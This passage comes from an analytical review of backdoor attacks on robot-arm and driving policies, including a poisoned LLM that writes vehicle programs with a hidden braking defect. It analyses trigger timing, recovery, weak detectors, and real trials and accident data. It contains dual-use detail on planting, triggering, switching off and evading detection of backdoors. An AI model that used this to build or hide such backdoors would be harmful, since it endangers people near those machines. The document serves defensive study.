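The calculated rates for π0 are within one percentage point of these. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack was less effective on LIBERO-Goal because its more complex tasks offer more varied paths and more chances to recover. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because LIBERO-10 lost a larger share of its successes than LIBERO-Goal did, even though it has the longest tasks and the lowest normal success rate.

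These figures measure outcomes, unlike the DropVLA rates, but they count every failure the same way, whether the hand misses the object, knocks it over, or grasps it badly and drops it later.

### Longer chunks and later triggers

To test the role of action chunks, Xu and colleagues compared policies that output different numbers of actions at a time. With chunks of four actions instead of one, the policy could no longer correct its course after every movement, and the attack success rate rose substantially. The rate levelled off with longer chunks.

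Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the drift grows in proportion to the chunk's length. The direction of the effect fits, but a success rate can't confirm proportional growth, because it counts failed grasps without measuring how far the hand drifted. If a hand can be 2 cm off and still pick up the bowl, drifts of 3 cm and 6 cm each count as one failure. This would also explain the levelling off, which they attribute to the limited length of LIBERO's tasks.

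Xu and colleagues' comparison of starting distances shows that the drift also needs time. Triggers that started well before the 15 cm mark, or stayed on for the whole run, were about as effective as the standard one. A trigger at 5 cm was much less effective, which they attribute to the short distance left for the drift to build up.

The same pattern appears in a simple example. Suppose that at each step the hand moves 1 cm closer to the bowl and the backdoor adds 3 mm sideways, and that the hand can pick up the bowl if it is within 2 cm of the target. From 15 cm away, the hand ends up 4.5 cm off and misses, but from 5 cm away it ends up only 1.5 cm off and still picks up the bowl.

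Chunking may add to this effect. If the hand moves 8 cm during a chunk of eight actions, a trigger at 5 cm may appear after the final chunk has started, and the network would not run again until after the grasp. Long chunks give a drift more time to accumulate, but they also make the network more likely to miss a late trigger.

### Why timing affects a drop and a miss differently

Opening the gripper is a discrete change, so one command can drop the bowl. Causing a missed grasp takes many small offsets, and the policy can correct them if the trigger ends early. The following invented example compares the two on a 40-step task.

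The hand approaches a bowl with its fingers open during steps 1 to 20, holds the bowl during steps 21 to 35, and is empty during steps 36 to 40. One backdoor forces the fingers open, and the other adds 3 mm of sideways drift per step. The network runs at every step. After the trigger disappears, the policy removes a fifth of the remaining deviation at each step. The grasp fails if the hand is more than 2 cm out of position after step 20.

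| Trigger length | Starting steps from which a forced opening releases the bowl | Starting steps from which the drift causes a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 10 steps | 20 of 31 | 5 of 31 |

A single open command releases the bowl at any of the 15 steps when the hand is holding it. At the other 25 steps it has no effect because the fingers are already open. A single step of drift moves the hand 3 mm and never causes a miss.

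Ten triggered steps can produce 3 cm of drift, but only if the trigger starts at the right time. If it starts at step 9, it ends after step 18, and two steps of correction reduce the deviation to 1.9 cm. If it starts at step 15, the fingers close after six steps of drift, when the deviation is 1.8 cm. The grasp fails only if the trigger starts at one of steps 10 to 14. A forced opening works over a much wider range of start times, since the trigger only needs to overlap with the time when the hand is holding the bowl.

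A missed grasp usually leaves the bowl standing, whether the hand was off by 3 cm or 5 cm. The harm from forcing the hand open depends on timing, since the same action may be harmless at step 21 and break the bowl at step 30.

Neither DropVLA nor SilentDrift varied the length of the trigger by itself. In DropVLA, the falling object ended the trigger, and in SilentDrift, starting the trigger earlier also gave it more time. We therefore don't know how few triggered steps would cause either failure in LIBERO.

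### Attacks that take over the whole task

Other VLA backdoors keep the trigger in view and disrupt or replace the entire task. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor with no particular target action. The trigger changes how the model represents the scene, so the later parts of the network produce movements that don't fit the task. In tests of three triggers, the backdoored OpenVLA models completed 93% to 100% of LIBERO tasks when the trigger was absent and 0% to 5% when it was present.

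BadVLA's attack success rate (ASR) is also reduced by any loss of normal performance. In one test on LIBERO-10, every triggered trial failed, but the reported ASR is 98.2% because the model's success rate without the trigger had fallen from 96.7% to 95.0%.

Li and colleagues' backdoor, BackdoorVLA, forces a whole sequence of actions. It succeeded in 58.4% of triggered trials on average across three models in simulation, and in 50% on the Franka arm. On LIBERO-10 the average was only 28%. The trigger combined an object with a phrase in the instruction, and moving the camera doesn't change the phrase. This may be one reason it did better on the real arm than DropVLA's cube, although the two tests measured different things.

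Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, altered 1% of the demonstrations so that the robot would pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate instead of doing its assigned task. Across four models and four LIBERO suites, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered episodes on average.

They also recorded how far each episode got through approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement. On LIBERO-Spatial, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object, both with their backdoor and with the two older ones used for comparison. The older attacks failed at later stages. The share of episodes still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lift and release with GoBA, and by 45 points between release and stable placement with their version of BackdoorVLA.

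A successful takeover therefore needs a long series of correct movements, each of which can go wrong. Ruining the original task is much easier. On LIBERO-Goal, GoBA made OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, fail 94.2% of its assigned tasks, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6% of episodes. A drop or a missed grasp is closer to ruining the task than to a takeover. But DropVLA and SilentDrift specify how the arm should go wrong, so the failure can be connected to a particular moment. When a trigger stays in view throughout a failed episode, any of the robot's actions could have caused the failure.

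Huang and colleagues ran 80 triggered trials on a real six-jointed arm. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of them and failed its assigned task in 72. It also failed its assigned task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for roughly 40 of the 72 failures. In 26 of the triggered trials the arm completed neither task, and we can't tell from the success rates whether it dropped something or ran out of time.

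### What a failed episode leaves out

Every task-success rate in these studies has the same problem. Four hypothetical episodes of "put the bowl on the plate" show how little the result depends on what happened to the bowl.

| Event | Gripper forced open while holding the bowl? | Task result | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand closes beside the bowl and never touches it | No | Failed | None |
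| The bowl falls 5 cm, lands upright, and time runs out | Yes | Failed | None |
| The bowl falls 80 cm onto a stone floor and breaks | Yes | Failed | Permanent |
| The bowl falls 5 cm, and the arm picks it up and delivers it | Yes | Succeeded | None |

The first three episodes would be equally bad by SilentDrift's measure, and the last three would be equally successful attacks by DropVLA's. Even combined, the two measures wouldn't separate the broken bowl from the rest, because the second and third episodes have the same result on both.

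LIBERO models the bowl as a rigid body, so it can't break when dropped, and the next episode starts with the bowl back on the table. This reset allows hundreds of comparable trials, but it also removes the lasting consequences that make dropping an object worse than failing to grasp it.

The simulator calculates the position and speed of every object at every time step. Researchers could therefore record the height at which the hand released an object, the object's landing speed and the number of further attempts to grasp it. They could then at least distinguish a landing at 1 m/s from one at 4 m/s in the results.

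## Whether the policy recovers after the trigger disappears

After the trigger disappears, a simulated arm that has dropped a bowl may pick it up again or move to the plate without it. Whether the arm has recovered depends on whether the policy's actions return to normal, the machine's state returns to a safe range, and the robot completes the task.

Recovery requires both a safe state and a completed task, so a return to normal actions is not enough. A policy that opens the gripper at step 40 may give sensible commands from step 41 onwards, but the cup it dropped is already broken. A car that swerves and returns safely to its lane may have missed its exit and run out of time. Completing the task is not enough either, since a car can still reach its destination after scraping a parked van.

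"Normal" also needs a standard of comparison, and the fair one is what a clean policy would do in the same state. If the arm has dropped the cup onto the table, the right action at step 41 is to reach down. In the undisturbed run, the arm would be lifting the cup at that step, so reaching down would look like a large error by comparison.

### Four reasons why a run may not recover

- The physical state is lost. The cup has broken or the car can no longer stop in time, and no policy could repair the situation.
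- The policy is in a state that its training didn't cover. A way back exists, but the policy doesn't know it.
- A trace of the attack remains inside the controller. The policy may remember the triggered observation, or the machine may still be working through an action chunk that the policy produced while the trigger was visible.
- The attacker trained the backdoor to persist after the trigger has gone.

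A failed run may look the same on video in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Clearing the policy's memory will not repair a broken cup, and more training on recoveries may not remove a backdoor that the attacker trained to persist.

### One long trigger or many short ones

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two trigger schedules. In the first, the trigger appears once, at a random moment, and stays for several consecutive control steps, the number of which is the trigger length. In the second, the trigger appears for one step at regular intervals. The trigger interval is the number of steps from one appearance to the next, so an interval of 50 in a 1,000-step run gives 20 triggered steps.

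They altered 10% of the recorded data for four tasks (three simulated walking robots and a simulated car) and trained agents with nine learning algorithms. Their backdoor makes a policy imitate an agent trained to earn as little reward as possible, so the wrong action varies with the state. As a check, they showed the trigger to clean agents at an interval of 20. Clean agents lost 3.3% of their performance on average and backdoored ones lost 27.4%, so most of the damage came from the backdoor rather than the disturbed observation.

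The table gives their results for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, averaged over the nine algorithms. The last column is the lost reward divided by the number of triggered steps.

| Trigger | Triggered steps | Average return | Points lost per triggered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,847 | – |
| One step in every 50 | 20 | 3,384 | 23 |
| One step in every 20 | 50 | 2,934 | 18 |
| One step in every 10 | 100 | 2,367 | 15 |
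| 5 steps in a row | 5 | 3,494 | 71 |
| 10 steps in a row | 10 | 2,568 | 128 |
| 20 steps in a row | 20 | 1,606 | 112 |

These returns cover the whole run, including the part before the trigger, so they measure recovery only indirectly. Without a trigger, the runner earns about 3.8 points per step. If it earned nothing during 20 triggered steps and then ran as before, it would lose 77 points. It lost 2,241, so well over nine-tenths of the loss must have come after the trigger disappeared.

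An isolated wrong action is far less harmful. Twenty triggered steps in a row lower the score nearly five times as much as twenty spread out. At an interval of 50 steps, each one lowers the score by an average of 23 points, about what the runner gains in six steps. Either the runner usually stumbles briefly and carries on, or it is usually unharmed and occasionally loses much more.

HalfCheetah's 58% loss of return doesn't give a recovery rate unless we know when the 20-step triggers began. If they were spread evenly over the run, a runner that never recovered would lose about half its return on average, so a 58% loss would suggest that hardly any recovered. But the result for Hopper, the one-legged robot, suggests that the triggers may have come mostly early in the runs. A 20-step trigger cut one Hopper agent's return from 3,564 to 732, about a fifth of its original value. With an even spread,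 the agent would have kept about half its return even if it had fallen as soon as the trigger appeared. If HalfCheetah's triggers also came mostly early, a runner that never recovered would have lost around 80%, and a fair share of the runners must have recovered at least partly.

In the driving task, a 20-step trigger reduced performance by 9% for a policy trained with implicit Q-learning and by 54% for one trained with batch-constrained Q-learning. The first policy may have been better at returning to its lane, or its backdoor may have worked less reliably. Returns don't distinguish between these explanations, so a recovery experiment must also record whether the policy took the wrong action when the trigger appeared.

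### The jump between five steps and ten

Dai and colleagues repeated these tests with their own backdoor, TrojanTO, and with the BAFFLE backdoor for comparison. The returns are normalised so that 1 is a clean model's performance.

| Trigger | TrojanTO | BAFFLE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 0.751 |
| One step in every 50 | 0.398 | 0.619 |
| One step in every 20 | 0.273 | 0.558 |
| One step in every 10 | 0.162 | 0.479 |
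| 5 steps in a row | 0.766 | 0.514 |
| 10 steps in a row | 0.018 | 0.558 |
| 20 steps in a row | 0.018 | 0.484 |

With TrojanTO, five triggered steps reduce the robot's reward only slightly, but ten remove almost all of it. Dai and colleagues call this proof that their attack can "hijack the entire policy trajectory", but a simpler explanation is that the robot fell over. In the standard versions of Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, a fall ends the run, so the robot earns no more reward. A fall would also explain why ten and twenty steps give the same result, because if the first ten make a fall inevitable, ten more can't lower the reward further.

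Dai and colleagues say these figures are averages over five random seeds, but they don't name the tasks. They say they followed BAFFLE's method, which suggests they used the walking robots. In their main experiments, TrojanTO models without a trigger scored 0.77 to 0.88 on Hopper, at least 0.98 on HalfCheetah and at least 0.93 on Walker2D. The 0.866 in the table fits Hopper best, but an average over several tasks could also produce it. If the table covers only HalfCheetah, the simple form of the fall hypothesis fails, because the standard HalfCheetah run continues for its full length whatever the robot does.

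Rewards from before the trigger count towards the robot's return, so a score of 0.018 (1.8%) means that the trigger appeared almost at the start, unless later penalties cancelled the earlier rewards. A robot that has barely begun to move may respond quite differently from one at full speed, so the jump doesn't establish that ten steps are always fatal or that five are always safe.

The interval results allow a rough estimate for a single step. Suppose that each isolated triggered step ends the run with probability p and otherwise has no effect. If a 1,000-step run contains n evenly spaced triggers, the first of them after one full interval, the share of the normal return that survives is

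(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/(np).

Dividing the three interval results by 0.866 and solving for p gives about 9% for an interval of 50, 6% for an interval of 20 and 5% for an interval of 10. By this estimate, the robot survives a one-step trigger more than nine times in ten. The estimate is crude. If a disturbance lingered, p should be higher when the triggers come closer together, but here it is lower. Slower running after each trigger would reduce the return even without any falls.

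Even so, ten independent steps with these probabilities would end between 40% and 61% of runs, while ten consecutive steps ruined almost all of them. We would expect this if each wrong action pushed the robot closer to the edge of its region of attraction before it had time to return.

The BAFFLE backdoor shows no such jump in the same test, and ten triggered steps did slightly less damage than five. Across all of Dai and colleagues' main experiments, BAFFLE's trigger produced the target action only 37% of the time. When a trigger is this weak, the policy can appear to recover well because it had less to recover from.

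### Memory that outlasts the trigger

Parts of a controller that store past observations can stay wrong after the input returns to normal. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from the perception software of self-driving cars. It studies an attack on object trackers, which estimate each object's speed and path. The attack alters the camera image at run time and uses no backdoor in the model.

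Detectors occasionally miss an object or report one that isn't there, so a tracker keeps a known object for a while after the detections stop and accepts a new one only after several consecutive detections. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are to keep an object for 60 frames (2 s) and to accept a new one after 6 frames (0.2 s).

These settings protect against an attack that only hides an object, because the attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. With a 98% success rate per frame, that happens only 30% of the time if the frames are independent. But if a few false detections give the tracker a wrong speed for the object, the same settings prolong the error. Even after the detector detects the object in its true place again, the tracker continues the false path for up to 2 s and takes up to 0.2 s to accept the real object as a new one.

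Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips of recorded driving, so no car responded to the false path. The attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed at the detector alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. If the tracker loses the real object for 0.2 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s that should already be braking goes another 4 m before it brakes. With brakes that give 7 m/s², it would then hit a stationary obstacle at 7.5 m/s. If the tracker instead wrongly shows a parked car cutting in, 2 s of full braking slows the car from 20 to 6 m/s, which endangers anyone behind.

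Policies can also have memory. The models in Dai and colleagues' study, for example, take a short window of past steps as input, and their persistent backdoor didn't weaken while a triggered state remained in that window. For the walker, the combined score for attack success and normal performance was 0.88 when the wrong action continued for 5 more steps and 0.97 when it continued for 15.

Another input to these models can preserve the trigger's effects for longer. At each step, the models receive the total reward they should still collect, and the software updates this target by subtracting the reward just earned. Suppose the target is 3,600 points over 1,000 steps. If the robot stumbles and earns nothing for 20 steps, its target is 72 points too high for the rest of the run. The model may then face combinations of state and target that its training data didn't contain, long after the trigger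 has left the window. An error of 72 points probably matters little, but a longer stumble would cause a larger error. This mechanism is possible given how the models work, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it.

A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, has no fixed window. If one of its internal values keeps 95% of its size at every step, 36% of a disturbance remains after 20 steps and 8% after 50. Training can also teach the network to hold a value unchanged, so a backdoor can be built to last. Yu and Liu's highway policy, for example, keeps trying to crash after the other car has finished the manoeuvres that form the trigger.

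A policy without memory can continue the attack only if something it still observes keeps the backdoor active. The wrong action can produce that observation. On the ring road, for example, accelerating kept the trigger condition true.

### A word that switches the backdoor off

An attacker can also build an off switch into a backdoor. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) used recorded demonstrations from a small robot arm to train backdoors into SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter VLA. In one version, the trigger combines a false reading of the arm's joint positions with a particular word at the end of the instruction. A different word suppresses the wrong action even while the false reading continues. Another version also requires a pattern in the camera image.

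The table gives the share of test frames in which the policy took the attacker's action, and how often its response counted as normal with the off word.

| Backdoor and task | Attack success rate (action), on word | Attack success rate (action), off word | Normal response, off word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading and word, sorting cubes | 67% | 0% | 95% |
| Joint reading and word, pick and place | 66% | 0% | 86% |
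| Joint reading, image and word, sorting cubes | 71% | 0% | 91% |
| Joint reading, image and word, pick and place | 63% | 0% | 93% |

This is good evidence that the instruction can control the backdoor, but only weak evidence about recovery. The scores come from 100 recorded frames held out of training. The policy outputs an action for each frame, but that action doesn't move an arm or change the next frame. The test therefore shows that the off word restores normal actions in states the original demonstrations reached. It doesn't show whether the off word would bring back an arm that had already moved the wrong way for two seconds.

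The trigger's duration also matters. Syeda and Elmahallawy supply the false joint reading at every step of an affected episode, whatever the arm is doing. The trigger never disappears, so their experiment doesn't test what happens after a brief one. In a moving robot, the false reading would also interfere with control even if the attack were suppressed, because the policy would receive a slightly altered version of the arm's starting position throughout the task and would have to judge the real position from the cameras.

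The study does show how much of an attack can remain in an unfinished chunk. SmolVLA outputs actions in chunks of 50. On the sorting task, about 67% of the actions in a triggered chunk matched the attacker's target when the trigger combined the joint reading with a word, and 76% when it combined the joint reading with an image pattern. One run of the network therefore produced 33 to 38 wrong actions. If the arm carried out the whole chunk at ten steps a second, it could still be making wrong movements several seconds after the trigger had gone.

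In one illustration, a robot arm sorting hazardous waste moves away from its target when triggered, then returns and continues the task. A closed-loop test would check for this kind of recovery.

### Whether a detector can act in time

A detector might prevent permanent damage if it stops the attack between the first triggered step and the point of no return. The earlier examples give these time limits, assuming ten control steps a second and brakes that respond immediately.

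| Situation | Time available | Full control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper opens with a cup 0.8 m above the floor | None | 0 |
| Car at 20 m/s with no distance to spare | None | 0 |
| Same car with 5 m to spare | 0.25 s | 2 |
| Same car with 10 m to spare | 0.5 s | 5 |
| Ring-road car, 2.2 m behind a slower one | 0.8 to 0.9 s | 8 |

The detector has to collect evidence, decide and put a safe action into effect within this time. Whether a defence such as PolicyGuard, BehaviorGuard or TMT detects the problem fast enough therefore depends on the time left in the particular situation. A delay of three control steps would be short enough on the ring road but too long for the car with 5 m to spare. Delays counted in frames or network runs have to be converted into seconds before making this comparison.

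With a one-step trigger, a detector that reacts after the action can help only when the machine could still be saved but its own policy won't save it. An alarm is useless if the machine can no longer be saved, and unnecessary if the policy recovers well by itself. When an alarm can help, it must switch control to something better, such as a clean policy or an emergency brake. If the policy outputs actions in chunks, the alarm can also cancel those not yet executed, so an alarm after the first of SmolVLA's 50 actions would cancel the other 49.

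Catching one triggered step is difficult without many false alarms. Dai and colleagues tested spectral analysis, which flags inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network. On HalfCheetah, one setting caught every triggered input but wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones, or about 30 false alarms in a 1,000-step run. The next stricter setting gave no false alarms but caught no triggers. On Hopper and the walker, the method missed nearly every trigger at every setting. Requiring two suspicious steps in a row would reduce the 30 false alarms to about one if they occur independently, but the detector would then miss every one-step trigger.

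Other methods need a batch of data before they can detect a backdoor. Gong and colleagues tried activation clustering, which sorts many observations into two groups and treats an unusually small group as triggered. Syeda and Elmahallawy used a test that compares the overall distribution of a policy's actions with the normal one. It flagged all of their backdoors on both tasks, while Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual actions, caught only 1% to 18% of the attacks with an off switch. Comparing distributions is useful for inspecting a model before installation, but it can't react within a tenth of a second to stop a gripper from opening.

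Filtering the input before it reaches the policy avoids this delay. Dai and colleagues tried a filter that removes any part of the observation that doesn't fit a set of clean examples. In most settings the attack success rate fell to zero, but the robots kept at most 16% of their normal performance, evidently because the filter removed information they needed to walk.

### A test that would measure recovery

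An experimenter can test directly whether the policy recovers by using a simulator that can restore a saved state, as Grushin and colleagues' method requires. Before any trigger appears, the experimenter saves the physical state, the policy's memory, the unfinished chunk and the state of the random-number generator. Two runs then continue from that point, one in which the trigger appears for exactly one control step and one in which it never appears. The runs otherwise start out identical, so the trigger causes any difference between them.

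The saved moments should cover the whole task, including different speeds, distances and stages of a grasp. For a policy that outputs chunks of actions, the trigger should be present when the network runs, or the experimenter should report how often the network missed it. For each triggered trial, the experimenter should record whether the policy took the wrong action, when its actions again matched what a clean policy would do, whether the state stayed or became safe, and whether the robot completed the task.

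The recovery rate should count only pairs in which the untriggered run succeeded and the policy took the wrong action in the triggered one. Suppose there are 200 pairs, the untriggered run succeeds in 180, and the trigger produces the wrong action in 150 of those. If 120 of the 150 triggered runs end safely with the task complete, the recovery rate is 80%. Including the 30 runs in which the trigger had no effect would raise it to 83% if they all succeeded, even though the policy had no error to recover from in those runs. A test with few pairs can also miss rare disasters. If the policy recovers in all 100 runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

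Time to recover is the number of steps until the state is back within a set tolerance and stays there, for example for 20 steps. Requiring it to stay there excludes cases where a hand only swings through the right position. It is better to report the median over all runs, counting those that never recover as taking longer than any observed time. An average over only the recovered runs would be misleading, because a policy that fails in all the difficult cases would seem to recover quickly.

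The tolerance shouldn't require the two runs to match at the same instant, because a running robot that loses six steps' worth of distance stays behind its undisturbed copy for the rest of the run, even if it runs perfectly. For such a robot, the test should be whether posture and speed are back in their normal range. For a hand reaching towards a cup, distance from the intended path is a better measure.

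Further runs from the same saved state can separate the four reasons for failure.

| Change to the triggered run | If the run now recovers |
|---|---|
| A clean policy takes over after the triggered step | The state wasn't lost, and the failure lay in the backdoored policy |
| The simulator imposes the same wrong actions, and the trigger never appears | The policy can recover from the physical disturbance, so something in its memory, its chunk or its later observations kept the attack going |
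| The experimenter discards the unfinished chunk | The remaining actions caused the failure |
| The experimenter restores the memory saved before the trigger | A trace in the memory caused the failure |

If the run with imposed actions fails and a clean policy succeeds, the backdoored policy probably lacks the training to recover from that state. If the clean policy fails too, recovery may be impossible, or the clean policy may have the same gap in its training. A search over possible actions, like the one Yan and colleagues used on recorded traffic, could then show whether any actions would have led to recovery. Repeating the pairs with trigger lengths of 2, 5 and 10 steps would show the length at which recovery begins to fail.

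## Real robots, real vehicles and accident reports

Physical trials can only compare groups of similar runs, and the groups are often small. Three studies triggered backdoors in real machines, in addition to tests on large robot arms such as DropVLA's, which had a 20% success rate.

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked model cars and a commercial self-driving vehicle still in testing. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes an attack on an SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm controlled by SmolVLA.

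| Machine | Runs with trigger | Runs without | Speed | Trigger | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model car (Liu and colleagues) | 60 | 60 | 1 km/h (not given for parking) | Printed picture | Car leaves its lane, hits the car in front or fails to park |
| Test vehicle (Liu and colleagues) | 10 | 10 | Not given | Printed picture | Vehicle hits a cardboard box |
| TurtleBot3 (Huang and colleagues) | Not given | Not given | At most 0.22 m/s | Printed patch on the floor | Robot carries out the attacker's manoeuvre |
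| SO-101 arm (*!Imperio, smolVLA*) | 270 | 90 | Not given | Word in the instruction | Arm puts a brick on its target within 30 s |

(The 0.22 has no unit in the source, but metres per second is the usual one for such commands.)

None of the studies reports the distance at which the trigger took effect. In the robot arm study, the trigger word stayed in the instruction for the whole run, and the other two studies don't report how long the trigger was in view. No experimenter removed the trigger partway through a run, so these trials don't measure recovery.

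### A vehicle that didn't stop for a box

In Liu and colleagues' test vehicle, the backdoor was in a program rather than a learned policy. A person gives an order in words, and a large language model (LLM) turns it into a short program that calls the vehicle's driving and braking functions. The attackers altered the examples that show the LLM how to write such programs. As a result, an ordinary word in the order, such as "slowly", makes the LLM include a hidden defect, and a picture of a dog in a helmet activates it on the road.

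The trial can therefore show what happens when a vehicle doesn't brake, but not how reliably a backdoor would work in a neural driving policy. Recovery could also differ, because a program can check for the picture once and follow a different branch from then on, continuing the wrong behaviour after the picture has gone.

In a closed test area, the vehicle was told to drive straight ahead slowly and stop behind a box. It stopped in all ten runs without the picture but hit the box in eight of the ten runs with it. If the picture made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 2,000 such experiments. According to its records, the vehicle recognised the picture in eight runs, and Liu and colleagues attribute the two misses to distance and viewing angle. Every recognition apparently led to a collision, but with only eight cases, the true collision rate after recognition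 could be as low as about 70%.

In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle gave a warning and began to brake in the last half second before impact. It isn't clear which part of the vehicle did this. How much the braking helped depends on the vehicle's speed, which isn't given. Half a second of braking at 7 m/s² reduces speed by 3.5 m/s, or about 13 km/h. A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h would hit the box at about 7 km/h with 14% of its original kinetic energy, while one travelling at 60 km/h would hit it at about 47 km/h with 62%.

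The model cars left their lane, hit the car in front or failed to park in 14 of 60 runs without the trigger picture, and the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 runs with it. If both figures count the same kinds of failure, the trigger accounts for about 43 of the 57. The cars were slow, moving only 14 cm in half a second.

Another test on the model cars comes closer to a single triggered action. The triggered program disabled the car's motors in 82% of 60 trials. The command needs to run only once, because later driving commands have no effect while the motors are off. A model car stopped on a table-top road poses little danger, but elsewhere the danger would depend on where the machine stopped.

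### A mobile robot with a second sensor

The TurtleBot3's policy receives a camera image and 36 LiDAR distances, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The attacker's patch changed only the image. The robot carried out the target manoeuvre (turning left, turning right, driving straight on or stopping) in 83.5% of triggered trials, and in 76.3% with a second learning algorithm.

Older backdoors did worse on the same robot. BadRL, which produced the attacker's chosen action every time in simulated games, reached only 57.0% with the first algorithm, and TrojDRL reached 34.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the LiDAR, whose readings vary from run to run and are outside the attacker's control. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with a camera-only policy. The appearance of a patch on a real floor also changes with lighting and viewing angle, unlike that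 of a pattern drawn into a video game.

These rates count manoeuvres whatever their cause, so they may include turns the robot made to avoid obstacles. A fair estimate of the patch's effect would subtract the share of runs in which the robot makes the same manoeuvre at the same place without the patch. The backdoored robot drove almost normally when no patch was present, reaching its goal without a collision in 89.1% of runs, compared with 91.1% for a clean robot.

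The triggered manoeuvre also affects how long the trigger lasts. For a turn, the target commands are 0.13 m/s forwards and 1.8 radians per second of rotation, if the units are the usual ones, so the robot turns almost on the spot, on a circle with a radius of 7 cm. If its camera sees 30 degrees to either side, a patch in the middle of the image is out of view after 0.3 s. Driving straight on at 0.2 m/s takes longer, because the robot needs 1.5 s to cover 30 cm of floor and pass over the patch. If the target is to stop, the patch stays in view and the robot stays stopped until somebody removes the patch or moves the robot.

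One published series of photographs shows the robot driving forwards into an obstacle. The attack did not alter the LiDAR readings, so the policy was still receiving distances to the obstacle. A second sensor offers limited protection when both feed the same backdoored network. A separate program that stops the robot whenever the LiDAR detects something too close could have prevented the collision. At 0.2 m/s, even gentle braking at 1 m/s² stops the robot within 2 cm.

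### An arm that stops working at a word

*!Imperio, smolVLA* recorded 320 training demonstrations in which the SO-101 placed a Lego brick on a black square. It trained one model on these demonstrations alone, a second with one altered demonstration added, and a third with three added. Each model had 30 runs with normal instructions and 90 with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction.

| Altered demonstrations added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
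|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

In the first row, which serves as a control, the meaningless word lowered even the clean model's performance by about 22 percentage points, presumably because no such word appeared in its training instructions. The backdoor therefore explains only about half of the drop from 50% to 6.7% seen with one altered demonstration.

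With three altered demonstrations, the arm moved to one fixed pose and stayed there. This ruins the task but probably causes no harm, because the trigger word was present from the start, when the arm was not holding a brick it could drop. The model outputs joint positions, so a single normal action chunk would give the arm a new target once the trigger word was gone. The model might still be unable to begin the task from that pose.

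A test on recorded data did not reveal the backdoor in the model trained with one altered demonstration. The researchers compared the model's predicted joint angles with those in 80 held-out recordings and converted the error to a score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.94 both with and without the trigger word, but success on the real arm was about 50% without the word and 6.7% with it. Small errors may have accumulated as the arm moved in a closed loop.

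The score may also be too coarse. Its zero point is the largest average error in any condition, and the largest errors came from the model whose arm froze in the wrong pose. An error of a centimetre or two would hardly change the score, but it could be enough to miss a Lego brick.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Accident reports cover much higher speeds and real injuries, but without an attacker. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with the company's experimental self-driving software, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

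| Time before impact | Speed | What the software made of the pedestrian | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | A vehicle, outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | A vehicle driving in the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | A bicycle travelling in the next lane | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | 6.8 m/s² |
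| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | A bicycle in the car's path | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | A bicycle in the car's path | 46 m/s² |

The last column is calculated from the recorded speeds and distances, assuming constant, immediate braking and a stationary pedestrian. Local police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that road. For more than three seconds after the first detection, ordinary braking would still have stopped the car in time.

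The software lost this time because whenever it changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted no movement for an unknown object, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Between 3.8 and 2.7 s before impact alone, the classification switched several times. Discarding the earlier positions too soon turned a series of short errors in Tempe into one that lasted over four seconds. Jia and colleagues' attack on object trackers involved the opposite problem, in which a false path persisted because the tracker kept it for too long.

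### One second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact, then suppressed braking for one second by design. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash explains that Uber was worried about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they could trigger. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the person in the driver's seat time to take over, but the car sounded no alert until the pause ended, 0.2 s before impact. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the collision.

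This one-second pause is the closest thing in the accident to a brief triggered action. At ten control steps a second, it amounts to ten steps in which the car continued with its previous plan. The car lost about 1.2 m/s because it was already slowing down for a turn. A rough calculation shows what braking could have achieved from the start of the pause, when the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. The calculation again assumes that the pedestrian's position stays the same.

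| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Uber's limits at the time: up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s² each second | 15.5 m/s |
| Uber's limits after the crash: up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s² each second | 10.4 m/s |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops just in time |

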